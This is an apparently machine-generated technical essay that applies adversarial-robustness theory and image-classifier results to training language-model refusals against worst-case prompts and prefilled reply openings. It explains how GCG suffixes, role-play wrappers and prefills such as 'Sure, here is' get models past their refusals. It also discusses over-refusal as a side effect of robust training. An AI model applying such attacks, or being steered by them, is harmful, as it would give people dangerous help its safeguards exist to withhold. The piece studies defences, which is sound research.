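# What adversarial robustness theory predicts about training refusals against worst-case prefixes

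## Refusal training as a game against the worst prefix

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs an opponent has chosen to make a model fail. It developed around image classifiers, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which an attack searches for the most damaging changes to each training image and the network then trains on the altered images. Language models have a similar weakness. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may explain it if someone adds a string of odd characters to the end of the request or types the first few words of the chatbot's answer. Researchers now apply adversarial training to refusals as well, and a decade of theorems and experiments on images offers predictions about the results. How well those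 predictions apply depends on how similar the two problems are.

### A reply as a series of states

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the draw produces a special token that ends the reply. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the reply and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, the probability of a whole reply $y$ is a product of single steps:

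$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model computes with them.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the reply so far and is everything the model conditions on when it picks the next token. The action is that next token, and the transition appends it to the state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds the usual convention for rewards, in which the reward is zero until the end token, when the whole reply receives a single score. The reply's part of the prefix does not record whether the model sampled those tokens or someone typed them in.

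Every prefix carries its own chance that the finished reply will be a refusal. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write it as $r_\theta(x, w)$, where $w$ is the response prefix, the part of the prefix that lies in the model's own reply. It splits up over the next token $v$:

$$r_\theta(x, w) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, w)\; r_\theta(x, w \oplus v),$$

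where $\oplus$ means "followed by". Only $w$ and its extensions appear on the right-hand side. A model can therefore refuse almost surely from an empty reply and almost never after an opening that agrees to help, provided it seldom writes that opening itself. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call starting on a refusal "safe entry" and getting back to one "recovery".

Refusal training mainly teaches the model to begin its replies safely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic form, in which developers teach the model to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. They use supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies among those the model generates. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*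 (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) points out that harmful openings are missing from both. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half a harmful answer, and once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, reinforcement learning has hardly any other openings to score. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

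OpenAI has since moved away from all-or-nothing refusal training. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues replaced it with "safe-completions", which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score to get the reward. A clearly unsafe reply gets zero, and a harmless partial answer can get a substantial reward. This widens the range of acceptable replies but leaves the prefix problem in place, because an adversary can still replace the opening of a safe partial answer. Most research on worst-case training still uses a plain refusal as its target.

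### Who writes the prefix

One kind of adversary controls only the prompt, so the model still samples every token of the reply. The adversary can rephrase the request, wrap it in a role-play, or append a suffix found by an optimizer. GCG, the best-known such optimizer, swaps tokens in the suffix until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

Another adversary writes the opening of the reply. In a prefill attack, he fixes the first $k$ tokens, $\hat y_{1:k}$, and the model continues from position $k+1$ by sampling from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{1:k})$. A typical opening is "Sure, here is", which, according to *INSEP* (2026), leaves the model in a state where it seems to have already agreed. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do this without special skill, and some companies have offered prefill to paying customers for harmless uses. Anthropic's developer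 documentation page *Create a Message* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun, with the reply begun as "The best answer is (" so that the model only has to supply a letter. Some of Anthropic's models do not support prefill and return an error instead. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have no such restriction. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 of them and obtained harmful answers from every one.

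The two adversaries often want the same thing. An optimized suffix usually works by making an agreeable opening probable, and Qi and colleagues accordingly treat it as an indirect way of prefilling. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, put both attacks in one frame: each picks a prefix $s$ at which the model favours a harmful continuation over a refusal. They measure this with a margin, for example

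$$\Phi_\theta(s) = \log p_\theta(\text{harmful span} \mid s) - \log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid s),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability of the span under the model. In this picture the start of the reply has no special status. Lyu and colleagues also let the adversary insert a harmful span in the middle of a refusal that is already under way, and prefilling becomes the case where the insertion point is the beginning.

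An adversary who writes prompts has to get the model to generate the agreeable opening itself, while an adversary who prefills inserts those tokens directly. A defence that makes such openings very improbable may therefore stop the first adversary without affecting the second. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results on how much protection carries over to prefill attacks. Its defence, which the main study evaluates only against adversarial prompts, cut the average success rate of prefill attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the attacks still succeeded more than 83% of the time on Llama3-8B.

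### The min-max objective

The formula behind adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who took it over from the older field of robust optimization:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In this formula, $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, and $\mathcal S$ is the threat set, the set of changes that the adversary is allowed to make. The loss $L$ grows as the network, with weights $\theta$, gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can produce, and finding that change is an attack on a given network. The expectation $\mathbb E$ averages this worst loss over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal D$.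 The outer minimum is training, which searches for the weights that make the average as small as possible.

For refusals the adversary chooses a prefix. Let $x$ now be a harmful request, $\tilde x$ the prompt that the adversary makes out of it, and $w$ a response prefix, which may be empty. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{(\tilde x, w)\in\mathcal A(x)} \Pr_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x, w)}\big[h(x,y)=1\big]\Big].$$

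$\mathcal D$ is now a distribution of harmful requests, and the threat set $\mathcal A(x)$ contains every pair $(\tilde x, w)$ of prompt and opening that the adversary may use for the request $x$. The model adds the continuation $y$, and $h(x,y)$ is 1 if $y$ gives real help with $x$ and 0 otherwise. Akhondzadeh and colleagues state the version in which $w$ is always empty, so the adversary controls only the prompt. Setting $\tilde x = x$ and allowing any $w$ of up to $k$ tokens describes an adversary who prefills. The function $h$ uses the original request $x$ because a disguised prompt may look innocent on its own.

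The limit of $k$ tokens matters because without it the adversary could write out the entire harmful answer except for its last word, and no training could make the result safe. For a similar reason, Struppek and colleagues hid the prefilled text from the judge models, so that they scored only what the attacked model had added.

If the maximum in this objective is close to zero for some request, then no attack in the threat set has more than a small chance of success on that request, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues made the same observation about images, and it is the main advantage of this approach over patching known attacks one at a time. However, a model can also minimize the objective by refusing everything, because $\mathcal D$ contains only harmful requests and nothing in the formula penalizes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. Training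 runs therefore add another term, such as the loss on ordinary instructions with helpful answers that Lyu and colleagues weight equally.

The training people run also differs from the formula in another way. Estimating the probability of harm requires sampling whole replies and judging each one, and those judgements give no direct gradient for the weights. The common substitute is to minimize $-\log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid\tilde x, w)$, which is small when a chosen refusal is likely after the adversary's prefix. In the method of Lyu and colleagues, the two players also optimize different scores. The adversary picks the prefix with the largest margin $\Phi_\theta$, and training then minimizes the refusal loss at that prefix. They reasonably call this a practical surrogate, but a theorem about the min-max objective does not automatically apply to it.

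### Average harm and worst-case harm

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over prefixes that appear in its data or in the model's own replies. This average can be low even when the worst case is bad. Suppose that, on some harmful request, the model samples a harmful first token with probability 0.001. After that token, it continues with a harmful answer with probability 0.8, and after any other first token it stays safe. On its own, the model gives a harmful answer with probability $0.001 \times 0.8 = 0.0008$, but an adversary who can write the first token raises that probability to 0.8.

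Now compare two ways of improving this model.

| | Average harm | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| Harmful first token half as likely | 0.0004 | 0.8 |
| Harmful continuation half as likely | 0.0004 | 0.4 |

The average does not favor either improvement. If the first is easier to learn, training will tend to find it, and a test with plain requests will show good progress. Only the second helps against a prefill attack, and it requires recovery examples, which are training examples where a refusal follows a harmful opening.

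Even without a prefill, the small average gives limited protection against repeated requests. Someone who sends the same request to the original model 1,000 times gets at least one harmful answer with probability $1 - 0.9992^{1000}$, or about 55%.

### What an attack success rate measures

Nobody can compute the maximum over $\mathcal A(x)$ for a real model, so researchers run particular attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends a good deal on how they count. Struppek and colleagues tried 115 openings per request, five variants of each of 23 kinds. One of their two rates counts a request as broken if any of the 115 works. The other counts only the requests broken by the single most successful kind. If one kind breaks only the first half of the requests and another only the second half, the first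 rate is 100% and the second is 50%. For a fair comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefilled opening, since repeated sampling alone breaks some models.

Any finite list of attacks can miss the worst one, so a measured success rate is at best a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this about their own defence. Two of their attacks never succeeded against one model, but they note that more searching might find one that does. Errors in judging can also inflate the rate. Researchers mostly use another language model to judge harm, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. Struppek and colleagues guarded against this by counting a success only when two different judges both rated the reply as strongly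 harmful.

### How text differs from images

The threat set for text is large, but its size alone does not make text harder than images. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{50}$ openings of 50 tokens, about $10^{225}$. A common threat set for images is far larger. It allows each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels to move up or down by as much as 8 steps on a scale of 255, which gives up to $17^{3072}$ altered images, roughly $10^{3780}$.

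Worst-case attacks are easier to search for in images than in text. Pixel values are close to continuous, so the gradient of the loss shows which small change to each pixel will raise it. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, repeatedly takes a step in that direction and moves the image back into the threat set if it has left it. When Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were all close together. This is decent evidence that gradient methods won't find a much higher loss, though it doesn't prove that the procedure finds the maximum. Text tokens are discrete, so an attack can't move from one to another in small steps. Rando and colleagues judge gradient-guided search over text to be so inefficient that it is close to random search, and report that human experts still find stronger attacks than automatic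 methods do. Adversarial training on text may therefore use attacks that are much weaker than the worst case.

Text also has no natural measure of a small change. Deleting the word "not" can reverse what a sentence asks for, while a complete rewrite may keep its meaning. Some methods avoid the discreteness of text with continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors representing tokens instead of the tokens themselves. This makes gradients usable, but researchers must still decide how large a change to allow. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) set the permitted distance to infinity and limited the adversary only by the number of steps it could take.

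Image classifiers and language models differ most basically in what the defender wants. An image classifier must keep the same label when an image changes slightly. The requirement has to limit the size of the change, because a large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which should get a different label. A language model, as Hu and colleagues put it, has to produce safe output whichever prompt it receives. No edit to the prompt makes a harmful answer correct, so the requirement itself doesn't limit the threat set. Researchers choose the limit themselves, such as 50 tokens of prefill or a list of known attacks. They also leave out cases that seem pointless, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text that the adversary has supplied. Results about images usually take the size of the change as given. Applying one of them to text requires choosing an equivalent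 measure, and that choice may determine whether the result is still meaningful.

### Terms and questions

Two terms from the image literature describe how well a model does at this game. The robust loss on an example is the model's highest loss over all changes in the threat set. For a refusal, that is the loss at the worst permitted prefix. The robust generalization gap is the robust loss on new examples minus the robust loss on the training examples. A model with a large gap withstands attacks on the requests it trained on much better than attacks on new requests.

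Robust overfitting is a rise in robust loss on test data while robust loss on training data keeps falling. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named the effect and reported it in image classifiers. Capacity is how rich a set of functions a model can represent. Researchers often measure it by the number of parameters or by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the model's functions can label in every possible way. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated threat set can alter the model's decision on an input. It gives an upper bound on the maximum loss, while an attack success rate gives a lower bound.

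The work on images yields three predictions, each of which raises a question about refusals. First, does adversarial training on prefixes reach a point after which further training makes the model easier to break on new requests, even as it gets harder to break on the old ones? Answering this requires measuring robust loss on unseen requests throughout training, since the final score alone cannot show a turning point. Second, does refusing from the worst prefix require larger models, or more examples, than refusing a plain request? The useful comparison is between models that differ in size or data but in little else. Third, can anyone prove that a model will refuse from every prefix in a threat set wide enough to include the attacks people really use?

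## Theorems about image classifiers: the data and capacity that robustness needs

Theorists treat an image classifier as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. They have used this definition to prove lower bounds on how many training examples robustness requires, how large the network must be, and how much accuracy on ordinary inputs is lost. The proofs all rest on assumptions about the data that refusal data may not satisfy.

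### Examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples that ordinary and robust learning need. Their main model has two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An example from class $y$ is

$$x = y\,\theta^\star + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta^\star$ is an unknown vector with $d$ coordinates of typical size 1, and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions the noise drowns out the signal in any one coordinate.

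Ordinary learning needs only one example. The weight vector is that example multiplied by its label, $\hat w = yx$, and the classifier labels a new input $x'$ by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x'$. The signal terms in this product all have the same sign and add up to $d$. The noise terms partly cancel, and their sum is only about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, a small fraction of $d$, so the classifier is wrong less than 1% of the time.

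An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ moves each one opposite to the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. After one training example, the weights are mostly noise of size $d^{1/4}$, so that sum is about $d^{5/4}$, and the drop in score exceeds the signal once $\varepsilon$ is above roughly $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in each weight by $\sqrt n$, so the classifier withstands the attack when $n$ is at least about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

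No other algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learning method has an expected robust error of about one half, as bad as guessing. In the proof, they draw $\theta^\star$ at random. Given the examples, the next positive input then has a Gaussian distribution centred at some $\bar z$, and the next negative input has the same distribution centred at $-\bar z$. If there are few examples, every coordinate of $\bar z$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The adversary can therefore subtract $\bar z$ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, which gives both the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. For a constant $\varepsilon$, the gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust learning grows like $\sqrt d$. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers,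 so $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

The result depends heavily on the type of data. In a second model, each coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the adversary can again move it by less than 1. Rounding to the nearer value undoes the attack, so one example is again enough. Text is also discrete, but this does not help against an adversary who replaces whole tokens, because the replacement is itself a valid token. Rounding could help only in continuous adversarial training, if the perturbed vector stays closer to its original token's vector than to any other token's.

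### Capacity

A network also has to be able to represent a robust function. In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) consider any $n$ points in $d$ dimensions that lie more than $2R$ apart, with any labels. A class of functions needs a VC dimension of at least $n$ to fit the points alone, and some networks can do this with order $n\log n$. To fit them robustly, a function must give each point's label to the whole ball of radius $R$ around it. They prove that this requires a class with a VC dimension of at least order $nd$.

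The proof uses about $n/2$ tiny clusters placed far apart, each with $d$ points arranged along the $d$ coordinate directions. For any labelling of a cluster's points, a hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones, so two disjoint balls of radius $R$ can cover the two groups. There are at most $n$ such balls, and a robust class contains a function for every labelling of them. The class can therefore label all $nd/2$ points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least $nd/2$.

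This case requires many parameters, because balls with different labels may almost touch. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, show that the number of parameters needed depends on the ratio of the perturbation size to the distance between differently labelled points. When the ratio is small, robust memorization needs about as many parameters as ordinary memorization, and it needs more as the ratio grows.

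The best-known capacity result is by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ of a function, the most its output can change per unit of distance that the input moves. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The function belongs to a class with $p$ adjustable parameters of reasonable size, and its output varies smoothly with them.
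- The labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2>0$, meaning that even a perfect predictor would have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Formally, for every bounded $f$ with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and some constant $c$,

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\Lambda^2}\right).$$

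Then, with high probability, any function in the class whose training error is below $\sigma^2$ by a margin $\gamma$ satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\Lambda \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network with about $n$ parameters may be able to fit the data, but its output will change sharply somewhere. Keeping $\Lambda$ constant takes about $nd$ parameters.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, $+1$ or $-1$. Isoperimetry keeps the values of any one function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ close together, so the function cannot be near $+1$ on a sizable share of the inputs and near $-1$ on another. The probability that it fits $n$ random labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/\Lambda^2)$. A class with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of about $e^p$ functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore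 at most $\exp(p-nd/\Lambda^2)$, which is negligible unless $p$ is at least about $nd/\Lambda^2$. This bound is nearly tight, because a function made of one smooth bump per training point needs only $n(d+1)$ parameters.

The bound covers every function in the class, no matter how it is found, so training a large robust network and then compressing it into a small one gains almost nothing. Having $nd$ parameters does not guarantee robustness. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes later work on random-features models, which stay non-robust at every size.

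### The bound in numbers

Bubeck and Sellke apply their law to MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. With all 784 pixels as the dimension, $nd$ is about 47 million. But digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that robustness needs one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The old rule of one parameter per example gives 60,000. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiments measured robustness on new images while the theorem concerns a fit to the training images.

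The choice of effective dimension matters even more for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in each picture, and arrive at 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40. Multiplying that by 14 million gives 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed.

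Suppose a refusal dataset has 10,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, each followed by a 50-token opening. The label is $+1$ for refusing and $-1$ for helping. If the model represents each token by a vector of 4,096 numbers, each opening has 204,800 coordinates and $nd$ is 4.1 billion, about half the number of parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. If developers freeze the model and train only 20 million added parameters, $p$ is 20 million and $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 14.

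This count makes sense only for an adversary who moves the coordinates of token vectors, as in continuous adversarial training. For an adversary who replaces tokens, $d$ has to mean something other than dimension. Peter points out that the law doesn't require coordinates. It holds on any space with a distance and a probability distribution, where $d$ measures how tightly smooth functions concentrate.

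For text, let the distance between two openings be the share of their $k$ tokens that differ. Changing one token then changes a function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ by at most $\Lambda/k$. If the tokens were independent, a standard inequality for such functions would give

$$\Pr\big(|f-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2k\,t^2}{\Lambda^2}\right).$$

Comparing this with the definition of isoperimetry gives $d = 4ck$, so the dimension is proportional to the number of tokens that can vary freely. With $d$ around 50, the same dataset requires about a million parameters, which is very few for a language model. The two ways of measuring distance give estimates that differ by a factor of about 4,000.

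All these figures are rough scalings. The theorem as stated also requires $n\gamma^2$ to exceed 20,000 at the very least, with $\gamma$ below 1. MNIST with a margin of a couple of percent falls far short of this, and so does a refusal dataset of 20,000 examples. The constants could surely be improved, but $nd$ is not a proven threshold for datasets of this size.

### The assumptions applied to text

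The calculation above shows that discreteness alone does not rule out isoperimetry. Dependence between tokens is a more serious problem, because each word restricts what can follow it, so there are fewer free choices than tokens. Requests also fall into topics, and a smooth function can easily take one value on chemistry and another on cooking. Bubeck and Sellke allow a mixture of several isoperimetric parts, which could account for topics. But requests within a topic still differ in language, tone and length, and smooth functions could vary with those differences too. Even for images, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether real data have the required structure.

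Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption altogether. For any distribution on a bounded space, and for any way of measuring distance that comes from a norm, they prove

$$\Lambda\gtrsim\gamma\sqrt{n/p}.$$

The proof has the same outline, but smooth functions now concentrate at a rate that does not improve with dimension, so the factor $d$ disappears. About $n$ parameters may then be enough for a smooth fit. Wu and colleagues argue that this matches practice, since networks with 10 to 100 million parameters can robustly fit ImageNet's roughly 10 million images. For the refusal dataset, this bound requires only about 20,000 parameters, too few to matter in practice. They also prove a bound of order $\gamma n^{1/d}$ that holds for models of any size, but with $n=20{,}000$ and $d=50$ the factor $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.2.

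Label noise is essential to the law, because without it a smooth function might fit everything. Noise in refusal data comes mostly from requests on which reasonable annotators disagree. Suppose that 5% of the 20,000 labels are effectively coin flips and the rest are clear. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.05, and a model that memorizes every label has a margin of $\gamma=\sigma^2$. Putting this into the bound gives

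$$p\gtrsim \sigma^2\,\frac{nd}{\Lambda^2} = \frac{1{,}000\,d}{\Lambda^2}.$$

Only the 1,000 contested examples count toward the bound. Bubeck and Sellke note that training can also avoid the bound by stopping before it fits the noise. They see support in Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping helps adversarial training on images.

It is less clear whether language models fit their training data this closely. Von Berg and colleagues describe them as large enough to reach almost zero training loss. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in a footnote to *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, warn that current models, trained on web-scale text, may not have more parameters than data. But in refusal training, a model with billions of parameters can certainly memorize 20,000 labels.

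Lipschitz smoothness is the assumption that fits text worst. Theorists have dealt with some of the technical difficulty. von Berg and colleagues observe that self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, is not Lipschitz in general. They prove a version of the law for classifiers with sudden jumps, replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This version still requires isoperimetry and a task on which no classifier in the class is perfect, and a robust fit again takes about $nd$ parameters. But the average distance can be large even when some inputs are very close to the boundary, and an adversary looks for those inputs. Das and colleagues extend the original law to cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Their bound weakens in proportion to the number of possible outputs, so it is weak for a vocabulary of 32,000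 tokens, though it could still apply to a two-way choice between refusing and helping.

A correct refusal policy is not smooth, because one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. If changing a single token out of 50 must flip the output from $-1$ to $+1$, the output has to change by 2 over a distance of $1/50$, so $\Lambda$ is at least 100. At $\Lambda = 100$, the required number of parameters, $nd/\Lambda^2$, is $10^6/10^4 = 100$. Smoothness is also too weak a requirement against an adversary who prefills. He may replace the entire opening, and a function with a modest Lipschitz constant can still change from refusing to helping over that distance. When the request is harmful, the model's decision must not depend on the opening at all.

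### Accuracy

Robustness can cost accuracy even when data and parameters are unlimited. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove this for a simple distribution. One strong feature agrees with the label with probability $q$, say 95%. Many weak features each have only a slight correlation with the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. The adversary can move every feature by a small amount, which is enough to make all the weak features look as if they came from the other class. It is not enough to change the sign of the strong one. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is $e$, then its accuracy under attack is at most

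$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,e.$$

With $q=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack.

This is because the attack creates inputs that the classifier has learned to label the opposite way. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary examples, and a classifier with 99% accuracy has to follow the weak features in most of those cases. Under attack, the weak features are misleading while the strong one is right 95% of the time. When the strong feature is right, the attacked inputs have the same distribution as the ordinary exceptions, so the classifier follows the weak features again and is wrong. Relying on the strong feature alone would give it 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, show a similar tradeoff. Training against changes of 8 steps out of 255 raised accuracy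 under attack from 0% to 42% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 80%.

If the strong feature is always right, $q$ equals 1 and accuracy no longer conflicts with robustness. Prefill attacks may be close to this case, because the adversary leaves the request unchanged and only the opening of the response is unreliable. When the request alone determines whether to refuse, the theorem does not rule out a model that is both accurate and robust.

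Adversaries who write the prompt create a different problem, one that more data or a larger model would not remove. Suppose someone asks for the lethal dose of a medicine and adds that she is a nurse. Among honest users, the remark is good evidence that the question is harmless, and a model that trusts it will serve them well. But anyone can type the same words, so a model that has to withstand the worst prompt must give the remark little weight. It will then turn away real nurses or answer people who only pretend to be nurses.

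### Why refusals may need little extra capacity

There is good reason to doubt that the capacity bounds matter much for refusals. No theorem discussed here covers refusals directly, so this doubt is an inference from the theorems' assumptions.

A model that refuses everything has perfect robustness and needs hardly any capacity. Its decision never changes, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. Schmidt and colleagues similarly note that an image classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust on one of the two classes. That classifier is useless because it gets the other class entirely wrong, but constant refusal exactly solves the bare min-max objective for refusals.

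The lower bounds depend on labels that vary unpredictably. Gao and colleagues require the class to fit every possible labelling, and Bubeck and Sellke require it to fit noise. Clearly harmful requests all have the same label, so they meet neither condition. Capacity should matter only near the border, where the model has to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones. The relevant $n$ is then the number of examples near that border. In the hypothetical dataset, it might be 1,000, as in the calculation with label noise, instead of 20,000.

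A model too small to follow the border between harmful and harmless requests in detail can only approximate it. If training puts most of its weight on robustness, the approximate border will lie on the harmless side and the model will refuse many requests that merely look dangerous, whereas with most of the weight on helpfulness, some harmful requests near the border will get through. A low attack success rate can therefore come with heavy over-refusal, so a test has to compare over-refusal at a fixed attack success rate, or attack success at a fixed over-refusal rate.

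The argument is weaker against adversaries who rewrite the prompt. A request written in code or placed inside a story may look nothing like the original, and a constant refusal helps only if the model recognizes the request. Each new disguise lengthens the border between what the model should refuse and what it should answer, since people also write harmless codes and stories. Prefill attacks leave the request in plain view, but the model still has to tell harmful openings from harmless ones. It must stop after the beginning of real instructions for a weapon and continue after a villain's speech in a novel. If it learns to stop whenever its own reply turns dark, it will spoil a lot of harmless writing.

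### Predictions

If these theorems and the argument about the border carry over to refusals, experiments should show the following.

1. Longer openings should require more training requests. With the number of tokens as the dimension, the square-root law of Schmidt and colleagues implies that going from 10 to 40 tokens roughly doubles the number of distinct requests needed to get attack success on new requests below, say, 5%. If the number does not grow, the law does not carry over in this form.

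2. When training includes no harmless requests, the smallest model in a family should learn to refuse after unseen openings about as well as the largest. If small models remain easier to break even though they are free to refuse everything, then robustness costs capacity away from the border and the argument above is wrong.

3. Among models with the same attack success rate, smaller ones should refuse more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and hardly any more of the rest. An equal rise in refusals of cake recipes would count against the argument.

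4. Suppose researchers assign arbitrary labels to borderline requests and train models to keep those labels after any opening. The smallest model that succeeds should grow at least in proportion to the number of requests. If the factor $d$ applies to text, it should also grow about fourfold when the openings go from 10 tokens to 40. If length makes no difference, only the weaker scaling of Wu and colleagues is left.

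5. Over-refusal caused by a shortage of capacity should shrink as models grow. Over-refusal caused by the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe should persist at every size. It should affect mainly requests whose harmlessness depends on something the user merely claims, and it should be much stronger after training against rewritten prompts than after training against prefilled openings.

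## Experiments on image classifiers: robust overfitting and its remedies

The lower bounds on data and capacity hold for any training method, so they don't describe how a network changes during training. In ordinary deep learning, long training rarely does harm. A classifier can reach zero error on its training images while its error on new images keeps falling, and practitioners usually train for as long as their computing resources allow. Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training on images does not share this tolerance for long training.

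### Robust overfitting

Their main experiment repeated one by Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. They trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, for 200 epochs, or passes through the 50,000 training images. They attacked every image with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten after 100 epochs and again after 150.

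Robust error on the test images, the share that the network gets wrong under attack, dipped to 43.2% just after the first learning-rate cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone who tracked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the overfitting.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on ImageNet.

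| Dataset | Largest change to a pixel value | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain. It comes from further training a network that others had released, and the final error fluctuated by about 9 points.

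Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the threat set. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps on CIFAR-10, and the decline is much milder at 2 than at the larger limits. If this carries over to text, long prefilled openings should cause more overfitting than short ones.

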